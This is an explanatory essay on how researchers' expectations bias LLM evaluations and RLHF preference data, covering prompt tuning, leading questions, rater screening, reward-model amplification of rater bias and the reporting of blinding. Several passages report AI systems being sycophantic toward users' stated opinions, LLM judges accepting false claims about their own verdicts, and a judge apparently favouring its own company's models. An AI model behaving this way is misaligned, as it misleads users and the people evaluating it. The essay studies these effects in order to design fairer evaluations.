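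*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined the mistaken conclusions that researchers can reach when they use models to label text. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of such mistakes, much less than the choice of model or task. This is reassuring about typical prompts, but a researcher who searches for a prompt that gives a particular result will end up with an atypical one.

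### More tuning for the favoured model

Researchers have mostly used automatically scored tests to measure the effect of unequal effort, such as when the engineer reworded prompts only for the new assistant.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the ranking. A developer who honestly reports the prompt that worked best during development would create the same bias.

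Even when two models are given the same prompts, the choice of prompts can change which model scores higher. With the standard prompts of a well-known set of benchmarks, o3 Mini scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested both models with several prompts that were more carefully structured. With the best of these, Claude's score rose from 76.3% to 80.6%, overtaking o3 Mini's. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap between the two models widened.

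Giving every model the same prompt is therefore not always fair, because the prompt may happen to suit one of them. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) optimised the prompt separately for each model. The new rankings had a correlation below 0.5 with those from default prompts on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. By contrast, *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found correlations above 0.9 after small edits, such as changing "Answer:" to "Correct Answer:". A team should therefore worry much less about a stray word that all models see than about hours of work on one model's prompts.

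### Writing and sending prompts blind

In the equivalent of Pfungst's main test, the team has someone write the prompts without knowing the hypothesis or which models will answer, and finish before any model runs. For the business plans, the team could give that person 50 plans and ask them to write what each owner might ask an adviser, without mentioning its interest in sales forecasts. If a question has a right answer, the writer ideally shouldn't know that either. A script should then send the prompts so that nobody rewords them.

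The team can easily check for remaining hints by showing the finished prompts, without any outputs, to a few outsiders and asking what answer the writer expects. If most of them name the same answer, the prompts need rewriting.

The most useful way to rewrite a prompt is to turn its statements into questions. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. Three models' answers to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than their answers to the questions. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since it is hard for an answer to agree too much with a user who has expressed no opinion. But sycophancy also increased with the user's certainty.

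Having the model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The reduction was larger when a second model did the rewriting and passed on only the question, which blinded the model being tested to the user's opinion.

Removing the user from the scenario can also help. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models often judged an action wrong when asked for an independent evaluation, but did not say so to the user who had done it. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had only a small effect in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, so removing the opinion altogether is safer.

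If the team tunes prompts, it should give each model the same number of attempts and hours, using practice questions that don't appear in the final test. No one should tune prompts for a model they helped build. The team should also disclose how many prompt versions it tried, as Vaccaro's template requires.

Follow-up questions need a script because researchers tend to question surprising answers and accept expected ones. Suppose a model guesses at random on questions with two possible answers and switches its answer 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", the rate in the 2023 experiment. Asking only after wrong answers raises its score from 50% to 73% (50% + 0.46 × 50%), while asking after every answer leaves it at 50%. The script should therefore send the same follow-up whatever the model says, with a control that asks for the answer again without expressing doubt.

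It is hard to avoid supplying the answer in an unscripted conversation. In April 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins published an essay about three days of conversation with Claude. According to *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, a set of teaching slides, Claude said that it did not know whether there was anything it was like to be Claude. Dawkins replied, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are." Claude's answer did not agree with Dawkins, so sycophancy can't explain it, but anything Claude said about itself afterwards was a response to a leading statement.

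Finally, raters should see the prompt and any earlier messages along with the answer, so that they don't credit the model with a point the researcher made first.

### One question in three forms

Suppose a company wants to know how its assistant interprets a clause in a lease. It sends three versions of the question, each 100 times in separate conversations, and requires the answer "tenant" or "landlord".

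- Leading: "Clause 7 makes the tenant pay for repainting, doesn't it?"
- Neutral: "Who pays for repainting under clause 7, the tenant or the landlord?"
- Reversed: "Clause 7 makes the landlord pay for repainting, doesn't it?"

Half of the neutral prompts name the landlord first. The table gives four invented results, as the percentage of "tenant" answers.

| Leading | Neutral | Reversed | How to read the result |
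|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96% | 94% | The assistant has a stable interpretation, which may still be wrong |
| 96% | 93% | 40% | It thinks the tenant pays but often gives way to a user who disagrees |
| 95% | 55% | 12% | It has little interpretation of its own and mostly repeats the user's |
| 48% | 60% | 75% | It leans away from whatever the user suggests |

A researcher who asked only the leading question would see almost the same result in the first three rows and would conclude each time that the assistant thinks the tenant pays. Asking the reversed question as well shows how the three cases differ. Like the deliberate cues that got wrong answers from Hans, it tests whether the way of asking can produce either answer. If it can, getting the expected answer is weak evidence of what the assistant thinks.

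The result in the fourth row resembles those of the newer models in Parikh's experiment, which were not swayed by "right?" but were swayed when the user plainly stated a preference. The company should therefore also try a pair of prompts such as "I think the tenant pays" and "I think the landlord pays".

The assistant should have to answer "tenant" or "landlord" because a model with a habit of saying "yes" would look like one that defers to the user. If the answer has to be yes or no, the company should ask two neutral questions, "Does the tenant pay?" and "Does the landlord pay?" Suppose the assistant says yes to the first 50% of the time and to the second 30% of the time. If exactly one of them must pay, the two rates should add up to 100%, so a total of 80% shows a lean towards "no". Averaging the 50% yes rate on the first question with the 70% no rate on the second gives an estimate of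 60% for "tenant". This works only if the lean affects both questions equally. Huang and Zhang found that pressure from the user often increased the lean towards "no", by up to 26.4 points, so answers to a leading yes-or-no question can reflect both deference to the user and a lean towards "no".

The company should spend its budget on many clauses with a few runs each, because one clause can't represent all leases. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. The rate was 16.6% for questions on epidemiology and risk factors and 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories.

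### When a skilled prompt is fair

Skilled prompters reasonably object that a model may fail a plain question because it misunderstood the format or answered too hastily, and that a better prompt can reveal an ability it already had. Kelly and colleagues' results support them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of groups it got completely right from 63.1% to 80.5%, and a reasoning setting contains no hint about the answer. So a neutral test can understate what a model can do, and may do so more for one model than for another.

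A prompt canain acceptable if it supplies a method, but not if it supplies the answer. For example, "Check whether a later clause overrides this one" is a method that a good lawyer would follow with any lease, whereas "Note that clause 12 overrides clause 7" gives away the answer. When the difference is less obvious, evaluators can test the prompt on new questions about leases that the prompter has never seen, because a method should still help with those.

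Each kind of prompt supports a different claim:

| Prompt | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Users' own requests, unedited | How well the model serves those users |
| One neutral prompt for every model | How the models compare on that prompt |
| Prompts tuned with equal effort, then tested on fresh questions | How the models compare after skilled prompting |
| The best prompt found for one model, tested on fresh questions | That this model can do the task, but not that it beats the others |
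| The best of many attempts | That success is possible, which is useful only if someone can recognise it |
| A prompt that hints at the answer | That the model can agree with an idea and develop it |

A team that wants to know whether a model could help someone cause harm should search hard for the best prompt, because an attacker would. A customer deciding whether to trust the model with routine leases needs evidence of how it usually performs, including the attempts that failed.

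## Collecting preference data for RLHF

When expectancy distorts preference data, training can build the distortion into a model's answers, whereas a distorted evaluation produces a misleading score. Developers select, instruct and correct the raters who provide preference data, sometimes for months, so the developers' expectations have many chances to influence the raters' choices.

RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two others, training on example answers and rewarding answers that can be checked automatically. Preference training largely shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define, so raters' judgments usually can't be checked against a right answer.

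### Who knew what in published projects

Developers have a difference in source to hide from raters only when the outputs being compared come from different models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, both outputs in a training pair came from a single model. Later projects mixed models, partly to get more varied data. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine outputs from OpenAI's own models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Anthropic used pairs from one model or from two (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Meta used two variants of its model for *Llama 2* (2023) and two different models for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The fullest recent account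 is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, which drew each pair from two of 17 models, including NVIDIA's own Nemotron 4.

Anthropic also used mixed pairs to monitor progress. Late in the project, it often used several new models at once, and the researchers used raters' choices between them to tell which was better. The same choices therefore served as training data and as an evaluation in which the researchers had a stake.

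The table summarises how each project describes its collection procedure. "Not mentioned" doesn't mean that raters saw the models' names.

| Account | Were models' names hidden? | Was the order random? | Were the team's hopes hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | The published rating screen shows "Output A" and no model name | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; raters knew which qualities to reward |
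| Bai and colleagues | Responses appeared as A and B; hiding names is not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; researchers and raters talked daily |
| *Llama 2* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; raters received feedback on their work |
| Wang and colleagues | Responses appeared as 1 and 2, and raters skipped prompts about the assistant's identity | Not mentioned, but the team checked for a lean towards one position | Not mentioned |

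Raters in most of these projects probably didn't see model names, since "A" and "B" are the natural labels for a comparison screen. But readers can't confirm this, and none of these descriptions mentions asking raters to guess which model wrote each response.

Response time can also reveal what kind of model a rater is using. Some of the models Anthropic's raters used were slower because they generated several candidate answers, usually 16, and showed the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. The raters noticed the delay and reported it because they were paid by the task, and Anthropic raised their pay. The delay let them tell when they were using this kind of model, but it wouldn't show which of two responses came from it if both appeared together.

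Bai and colleagues also suggest that expectancy may have affected some of their scores. The gaps between their older models were smaller than in a previous experiment. The main difference between the two experiments was how the models generated text, but by then raters had mostly been using better models, so their expectations may have changed too.

Researchers' preferences can reach the trained model through the instructions they give raters. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When the model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test their explanation, for instance by training a second model on choices made without that instruction.

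After raters have chosen, researchers decide which choices to keep. For Llama 2's safety data, Meta left out every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer responses. The remaining data can't be used to test that belief, though leaving out those pairs may be a sensible safety policy. Bai and colleagues let some raters edit a response, then recorded the edited version as the winner because it was the edited one, without having anyone compare the two. These pairs made up under 10% of the data from the project's last phase.

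A large data set may also depend on very few people. In the first stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 raters produced around 80% of the data. For InstructGPT, ranking nine outputs produced 36 pairwise comparisons, and usually only one rater ranked each set. A rater who preferred one model's style could therefore affect dozens of comparisons with a single ranking.

### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

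*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two standard ways to screen raters. One is to check how well they agree with each other, and the other is to keep only those who often agree with experts. At OpenAI, the experts were the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on ranking outputs, spotting sensitive content and writing answers to sensitive prompts. The approximate pass mark for the first two was 75% agreement with the researchers. They hired about 40 people.

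This kind of screening enforces a standard, which projects often need because a rater who can't tell that an answer contradicts its source will add errors to the data. But it also selects raters for their taste.

Suppose researchers who prefer cautious answers test 100 candidates, half of whom also prefer cautious answers and half of whom prefer direct ones. Candidates who share the researchers' preference agree with them on 80% of test pairs, and the others agree on 60%. If passing requires 75% agreement on 40 pairs, about 42 of the first 50 would pass but only about two of the other 50. About 95% of the resulting team would prefer cautious answers. Its members would agree well with each other, which could be mistaken for proof that cautious answers are better.

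Researchers' expectations about a particular model can also influence who passes the test. If the researchers know which answers came from their new model and favour them, candidates who like that model's style will pass more often and may later choose its answers without ever learning its name. Ouyang and colleagues say that researchers labelled data on the same screens as raters, so the model names were probably hidden from the researchers too, though they may still have recognised their own model's writing.

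Ouyang and colleagues openly acknowledge this influence, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They also collected ratings from a separate group who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters did. Screening therefore probably didn't create the preference, but the check can't rule out an influence from the instructions if both groups received the same ones.

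OpenAI's earlier paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), suggests that agreement with researchers is a weak guide to quality. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a 75% pass mark would have failed a typical researcher. Leaving out the raters with lower agreement did not help. Agreement between researchers was about 65% on the hardest comparisons and about 95% on those they had discussed with one another. The discussed cases may have been unusual, but discussion can clearly produce agreement without adding independent evidence.

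Bai and colleagues assessed raters on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and didn't filter raters by agreement. Agreement between raters and researchers was only about 63%. The researchers had tried having raters review each other's conversations, but those who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the choices were harder. A strict agreement test might therefore have removed the raters producing the most useful data.

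Wang and colleagues filtered individual ratings instead. Three to five people scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores closest together and averaged them. If five raters gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, for example, the team would keep the first three and round their average to 2, "better". The average of all five is 0.4, close to a tie. The two dissenters may have been careless, or they alone may have noticed a mistake.

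Agreement in the final data is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to removing outliers and pairs with large disagreements. The agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the remaining choices are right.

Companies that supply raters may also train them. In this project, Scale AI's raters mostly gave strong judgements, whereas raters from another supplier, Translated, more often gave mild ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have encouraged strong judgements, explicitly or implicitly. However, Translated's raters worked on prompts in languages other than English, and those prompts may have been easier and produced smaller differences between models.

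LLM judges can apply a standard to many more pairs than human raters can. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its LLM judges almost the same guidelines as its human raters, along with up to eight example pairs and their preference attributes. A slanted definition or example would then affect every pair the judges labelled, with nobody to question it.

### When the source can favour one output

Comparing two outputs from the same model protects against identity bias, even if the rater knows which model wrote them. A rater who admires the model may think better of both outputs, but that gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

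Raters' beliefs about the source of each response can affect their choice when a pair compares different companies' models, different versions of a model, or human and AI text. Raters who know that the developer updates its assistant every week may look for signs of the latest version and assume that it is better. A rater who recognises an answer edited by a colleague may also prefer it out of respect for the colleague's work.

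Instructions and expected style can affect both kinds of pair. Two answers from one model may differ in length, caution or layout, and raters who have learned that "good" answers are cautious will choose the more cautious one. Wang and colleagues told raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two responses if they considered them tied. The rule is explicit and has a reasonable purpose, perhaps to counter people's usual liking for length, but it still trains the reward model on a preference that the raters may not have had.

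### Adding bias to the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind Arena's rankings. Here each output's reward, *r*, takes the place of a model's strength, and we can add a term, *b*, for any advantage that output A gets from something other than its quality:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose that A and B are equally good, but raters choose A 55% of the time because they recognise its source. The rewards cancel, so

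b = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Bai and colleagues give the conversion from reward to Elo, the scale used in chess ratings and on many AI leaderboards. One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points, so a bias of 0.20 gives A a spurious lead of about 35 points.

Collecting more votes only makes the wrong answer more precise:

| Independent votes | 95% confidence interval for A's win rate | Apparent lead in Elo points |
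|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2% to 64.8% | −33 to 106 |
| 10,000 | 54.0% to 56.0% | 28 to 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 54.9% to 55.1% | 34 to 36 |

A careful analyst would conclude from 100 votes that the two might be equal, but with a million votes would be almost certain that A is better.

No analysis can estimate *b* if A always carries the same name, because raising *r_A* by 0.20 and setting *b* to zero predicts exactly the same votes. The team can separate *r_A* from *b* only by varying the source's advantage independently of the text. Random display order does this for position bias. For names, the team needs some votes with the true names and some with the names swapped. If A's advantage in log-odds is *d* + *b* under its own name and *d* − *b* under its rival's, then *d* is the average of the two and *b* is half the difference.

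Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's stories can be used to check this method. GPT-4's passages won 47.8% of votes with true labels and 61.5% with reversed labels, or −0.09 and 0.47 in log-odds. The average, 0.19, gives a predicted share of 54.7% without labels, and the actual share was 55.3%. The estimated bias is −0.28 in log-odds, or about 48 Elo points against text labeled as AI.

Training can turn a small bias in raters' votes into a much larger bias in the model's outputs. Suppose the reward model, whose input includes no names, gives the 0.20 advantage to A's style instead. Among otherwise equal answers, the one in that style always gets the higher score, although raters chose it only 55% of the time. Training normally penalizes moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional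 to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score.

InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. At the optimum, a bonus of 0.20 would then multiply the odds of the favoured style by e^10, or about 22,000, so a style that began in 1% of answers would appear in more than 99% of them. This calculation illustrates how strong the pressure can become and is not a prediction, because real training stops before the optimum and InstructGPT's main version had a further term that limited change. A larger penalty reduces the amplification, but it also reduces how much the model learns from the raters' real preferences.

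### Wu's experiments with swapped choices

Preference data can be consistently biased, but raters may also lack stable preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) examines this second problem. Its first experiment adapts a psychology method in which people choose between two faces and then explain their choice while looking at the one they rejected. Most people in the original experiment didn't notice the switch.

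Wu recruited 50 people online to compare AI responses from Anthropic's data. Each person judged 20 pairs, shown side by side in random order. After some pairs, a second page showed only one of the two responses, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked the person to justify the choice. Four times per person, that was the response they had rejected.

People failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). All 18 reports came from 11 people, and the other 39 reported none. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant then saw the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

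Wu used language models to sort the justifications, with some manual checking:

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit report that this wasn't the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Reasons too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

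The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of choices were arbitrary. More than a third of the justifications described the original choice, so these people apparently remembered something about their preference. Only about a fifth clearly defended the other response. Nine people reported no swap at the time but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have worked it out late, and some may have noticed but gone along with a page that explicitly listed the other response as their choice. Wu argues that demand characteristics can't explain the result, but his design can't distinguish people who failed to notice from people who noticed and kept quiet.

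A person who misses the swap may still have chosen well, because someone can compare two answers carefully, pick the more accurate one, and forget the details a moment later. In ordinary data collection, software records the choice when the rater makes it and nobody swaps it afterwards. The experiment is better evidence against relying on written justifications, which some developers collect to check quality.

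To learn whether a choice was stable, researchers have to ask the rater to make it again. Wu did not do this, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% consistency after three days. Wu's participants agreed with the choices in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the question, because the original raters judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmfulness in others, while Wu asked everyone which response was better.

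The second experiment tested 15 LLM judges on 200 pairs. After a judge had chosen a response and explained its choice, Wu thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0%. When Wu described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, judges accepted this claim at a median rate of 91.4%. The median excludes two judges for which a coding error had combined the two manipulations.

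Wu also had the judges first give their choice without explaining it. Four judges then accepted the false statement significantly more often, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others rejected it almost every time, whether or not they had first given an explanation. Wu concludes that some judges were checking the false statement against their earlier explanation, while others went back to the responses.

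These judges were models from 2024 and 2025. The experiment provides little evidence about a judge that reads each pair once and gives a verdict, because nobody is there to misquote it or argue with it. The results matter for systems that let a judge discuss its verdict with a user or another model. Teams that allow this should save the first verdict before the discussion starts.

In the third experiment, Wu swapped the winner and loser in some of the pairs used to train two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and one with 2 billion. He measured accuracy, or how often a reward model gave the chosen response the higher score, and the margin, or how much higher that score was. The average margin fell by half when he swapped 16.3% of choices for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Yet with 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9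 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss.

The Bradley–Terry model explains why the margin falls so much faster than accuracy. If a fraction *s* of choices is swapped at random, a response that used to win with probability *p* now wins with probability

s + (1 − 2s)p.

If 16.3% of choices are swapped at random, a response that won 90% of the time wins about 77% of the time. Its margin in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.21, but it still wins. As long as fewer than half of the choices are swapped, random swaps make the reward model less confident without changing which response should score higher. Nearly halving the margin therefore doesn't make the reward model half as good at choosing, but with limited data it will make more mistakes because the remaining signal is harder to learn.

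Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original data. The benefit of picking shrank as he swapped more choices, and inevitably disappeared at 50%, because choices swapped half the time contain no information. Yet even the scores from the reward model trained on those choices rose steadily as it had more answers to pick from, so a team that watched only its own reward model's scores would think that selection was working.

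The damage also depended on which choices he swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest margins. Wu considers swaps among close pairs the more realistic danger because raters are least sure about them. But unsure raters would pick the wrong response about half the time, and he reversed every one of these pairs, so his test is closer to a consistent bias than to indecision.

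The experiments simulated all of this corruption. No number in the first one, including the 91% figure for unreported swaps, estimates how many real choices are wrong, so together the experiments don't show that RLHF data have lost half their signal. But recorded preferences are sometimes badly wrong. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set with ratings by GPT-4. People found the bug only by reading examples months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the data set's examples.

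Larger data sets and several raters per pair of responses reduce the effect of random errors, which partly cancel out. They don't correct a bias that most of the raters share, which needs a different remedy.

### A protocol for collecting preferences

A team can apply most of what the evidence supports with ordinary annotation software.

1. **Choose the pairs by script.** Use two outputs from the same model where that gives enough variety. If the project needs mixed pairs, keep the key from raters and their supervisors, and treat a human edit as a separate source.

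2. **Show both outputs at the same moment.** Mask and shuffle them as in any blind comparison. If one kind of model is slower, add a delay to every pair.

3. **Write the instructions before reading the outputs.** State which qualities come first and what to do about ties, and test a second wording on a random group.

4. **Screen raters mainly on checkable errors.** Use test pairs in which one answer contradicts a supplied source or ignores part of the request. If taste has to be part of the test, have people outside the project label those pairs without knowing the sources. Admit some raters who took no taste test, and compare their choices with everyone else's.

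5. **Keep expectations out of the chat room.** Staff who talk to raters shouldn't announce new models or share win rates. They should answer each question in writing for the whole group, and save the answer with the date, so that analysts can see whether choices changed afterwards.

6. **Save every choice before filtering.** Record the rater, both positions, the time taken and the version of the instructions. Decide in advance how to handle outliers, then train a small reward model with and without the filter to see what it changes.

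7. **Measure the bias in mixed pairs.** Show a small random group the true names and another the swapped names, and calculate *b*. Keep these votes out of the training data, and tell the raters about the swapped names afterwards. Ask some of the blind raters to guess the sources once they have finished.

8. **Repeat some pairs.** Show about one pair in 20 to the same rater again after several days, in a fresh random order. Include a few pairs with an obvious winner throughout the project, because a sudden run of wrong answers may mean that software has reversed the columns.

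9. **Judge the trained model with different people.** *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that raters from the group that trained a model can show only that it learned to please them. Recruit new raters who have not seen the training instructions, and have someone else write theirs.

The measurement in step 7 needs the most raters. A team that can't afford it should at least have blind outside raters judge a few hundred pairs, and compare their judgments with the reward model's scores for the different sources. If the reward model favours one source by much more than the raters do, the team should look for the phrases or layout that raise that source's scores before using the reward model for training.

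## Checking how a published evaluation was blinded

Readers of a published evaluation can't reshuffle the pairs or question the raters, so they have to judge the blinding from the authors' description, which is often missing. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 medical studies in which people rated the output of language models. In more than half of them, the authors didn't report whether the raters knew the source of the answers.

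Clinical trials have had the same problem. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined trials that four leading medical journals published in 2010. It concentrated on open trials, in which at least some of the people involved know who is getting which treatment. In 125 of these, someone had to assess the main outcome. Even in an open trial, the assessor can be someone who doesn't know which treatment each patient received, for example a person who only reads the scans. Similarly, the developers in an AI evaluation know which model is which, but the raters need not.

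| Authors' statement | Medical studies of language models | Open clinical trials from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters or assessors were blind | 41 of 142 (29%) | 33 of 125 (26%) |
| They were not blind | 20 (14%) | 28 (22%) |
| No clear statement | 80 (56%) | 64 (51%) |
| Possible share with blind raters or assessors | 29% to 85% | 26% to 78% |

Tam and colleagues' figures leave one study unaccounted for. Some studies didn't report whether their raters were blind. The last row gives the share of blinded studies if none of these had used blind raters and the share if all of them had. Anyone who cites the review as showing that "only 29% of studies were blinded" is counting every study that didn't report this as unblinded.

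### What silence can mean

Some authors used blind assessors without saying so. Kahan and colleagues also looked at 100 trials that were described as double-blind and had an outcome to assess. The authors stated that the assessors were blind in 46 of these trials and didn't say either way in the other 54. Many of those 54 probably had blind assessors too.

Reviewers count blinding in a study's favour, so researchers who blind their evaluations have a reason to report it. If a paper doesn't mention blinding, that is therefore some evidence that the evaluation wasn't blinded. The evidence is weaker in AI research, where rating software often shows "Output A" and "Output B" by default and researchers may not think of that as blinding.

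Some studies also have only one source of answers, so there is no difference in source to hide. In a more recent review of 71 medical studies, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) classed only 38 as comparative. In many of the others, raters presumably scored the answers of a single chatbot. The raters' opinion of chatbots could still raise or lower every score, and the researchers could prevent this only by mixing in answers from other sources.

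When a paper doesn't say whether its raters were blinded, who they were is a useful clue. In Kahan and colleagues' open trials, assessors who had no other contact with the patients were blind in 15 of 21 trials, whereas the patients' own doctors or carers were blind in 6 of 25. Trial teams may hire outside assessors partly to blind them, so the difference doesn't show that outsiders are automatically blind. But a reader who finds only "two members of our team rated the answers" should assume that the raters could have known the source of each answer until the authors say otherwise. A screenshot of the rating page, a copy of the spreadsheet or an email to the authors may settle the question.

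Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of blinding in language generation research outside medicine, but reviewers have counted other omissions there. Only 8 of the 51 papers with human evaluation in Schoch and colleagues' sample gave the wording of their questions. *Better than Random* (2024) reports that, among surveyed papers in which people rated only part of a model's output, up to 39.3% didn't explain how the researchers chose that part. Belz and Thomson write in *HEDS 3.0* (2025) that researchers in the field commonly mention only the number of raters and the qualities they judged before presenting the average scores.

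We can't tell whether reporting of blinding in medicine has improved since Tam and colleagues' review, because Yang and colleagues don't list blinding among the details they collected. They found that most panels had five or fewer raters, and in a panel of two, one person's expectations affect half of the scores.

### Why "blind" needs an object

A statement that the evaluation was blind may not help much either. *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis*, published in 2025, has a section headed "Double-Blind Experts Evaluation". Three doctors rated summaries of patients' imaging records by three language models, without knowing which model had written each summary. The section doesn't identify a second blind group. The records were also anonymous, so "double" may refer to hiding the patients' names, which doesn't prevent a doctor from favouring one model.

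Each model's summaries carried the same letter, A, B or C, throughout. Fixed letters can let a rater's early impression of a model affect later scores, but there was little chance of that here because two of the doctors each rated the summaries for only one patient and the third for only two. Four patients are too few to rank the models, even with good blinding.

Older clinical trials were no clearer. Monaghan and colleagues describe a sample of "double-blind" trials published in 2001, more than half of which didn't report the blinding status of anyone involved. Under the 2010 CONSORT guideline, researchers should abandon the term. *Who knew?*, a 2020 proposal, would replace all such adjectives with the verb "blind", as in "We blinded caregivers and data assessors", so that authors have to state whom they blinded. It also includes a standard table of who knew what.

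In AI evaluation, authors also need to report what they withheld from raters, because the information that could bias a rater depends on the claim. When researchers use an LLM judge to score thousands of answers and have people score a sample to check it, they are claiming that people independently reach the judge's verdicts, so they mainly need to hide those verdicts. For *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), five AI researchers labelled examples without seeing which model wrote them, which data set they came from, how the real user had replied, or what the judge had decided and why. On a difficult set of examples, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with their main judgement 87% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 did so 77% of the time. If the raters had seen one judge's verdicts first, they would probably have agreed with it more often, whether or not it was the better judge.

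Morabito and colleagues also hid GPT-5's scores from the human raters when they checked its ratings of their participants' work. The raters were volunteers from their own lab who may well have known what the study was about, but they couldn't favour one group's work because they didn't know which description each participant had read. The check also helped test whether GPT-5 favoured work done with GPT models. It scored that work 0.33 points higher than the human raters did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher. Self-preference would produce a difference in this direction, but it could be chance (p = 0.07).

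By contrast, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports what it calls blind evaluations, in which its author rated 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scoring in 90% of cases. All 50 answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 under one experimental condition, so hiding the model's name would have made no difference. The agreement is informative only if the author couldn't see the automatic scores. Even then, it was probably higher than an outsider would have reached, because the author had designed the scoring rubric. The paper acknowledges this and treats the figure only as supporting evidence.

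LLM judges can also receive information that they shouldn't have. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), AI models described short animations of moving triangles, and LLM judges scored how far each description attributed intentions to the shapes, so that the scores could be compared with those of adults in an earlier study. An audit found that the judges' instructions included an expected score, such as 4 to 5 for animations on which adults had averaged 4.3. The human raters in the earlier study had no such target. The paper acknowledges that the target pushed the judges' scores upward and made the comparison with adults partly circular. Hiding the models' names from the judges could not have prevented this bias.

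### What the reporting standards require

The Human Evaluation Datasheet, the form for language-generation research, covers much of this indirectly. Version 3.0 (Belz and Thomson, 2024) includes the question "Were any of the researchers running the experiment among the participants?" and another about whether the researchers already knew any of the raters. Researchers also have to copy out the exact question that raters saw and describe the information on the screen.

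None of the form's questions about raters and experimental design is specifically about whether the raters knew the source. A careful researcher would mention this when describing the screen, but one who had never thought about blinding could fill in those parts and leave it out. The form is most useful to a reader when the researchers complete it before the experiment, as Belz and Thomson recommend, because the reader can then compare the plan with the published account.

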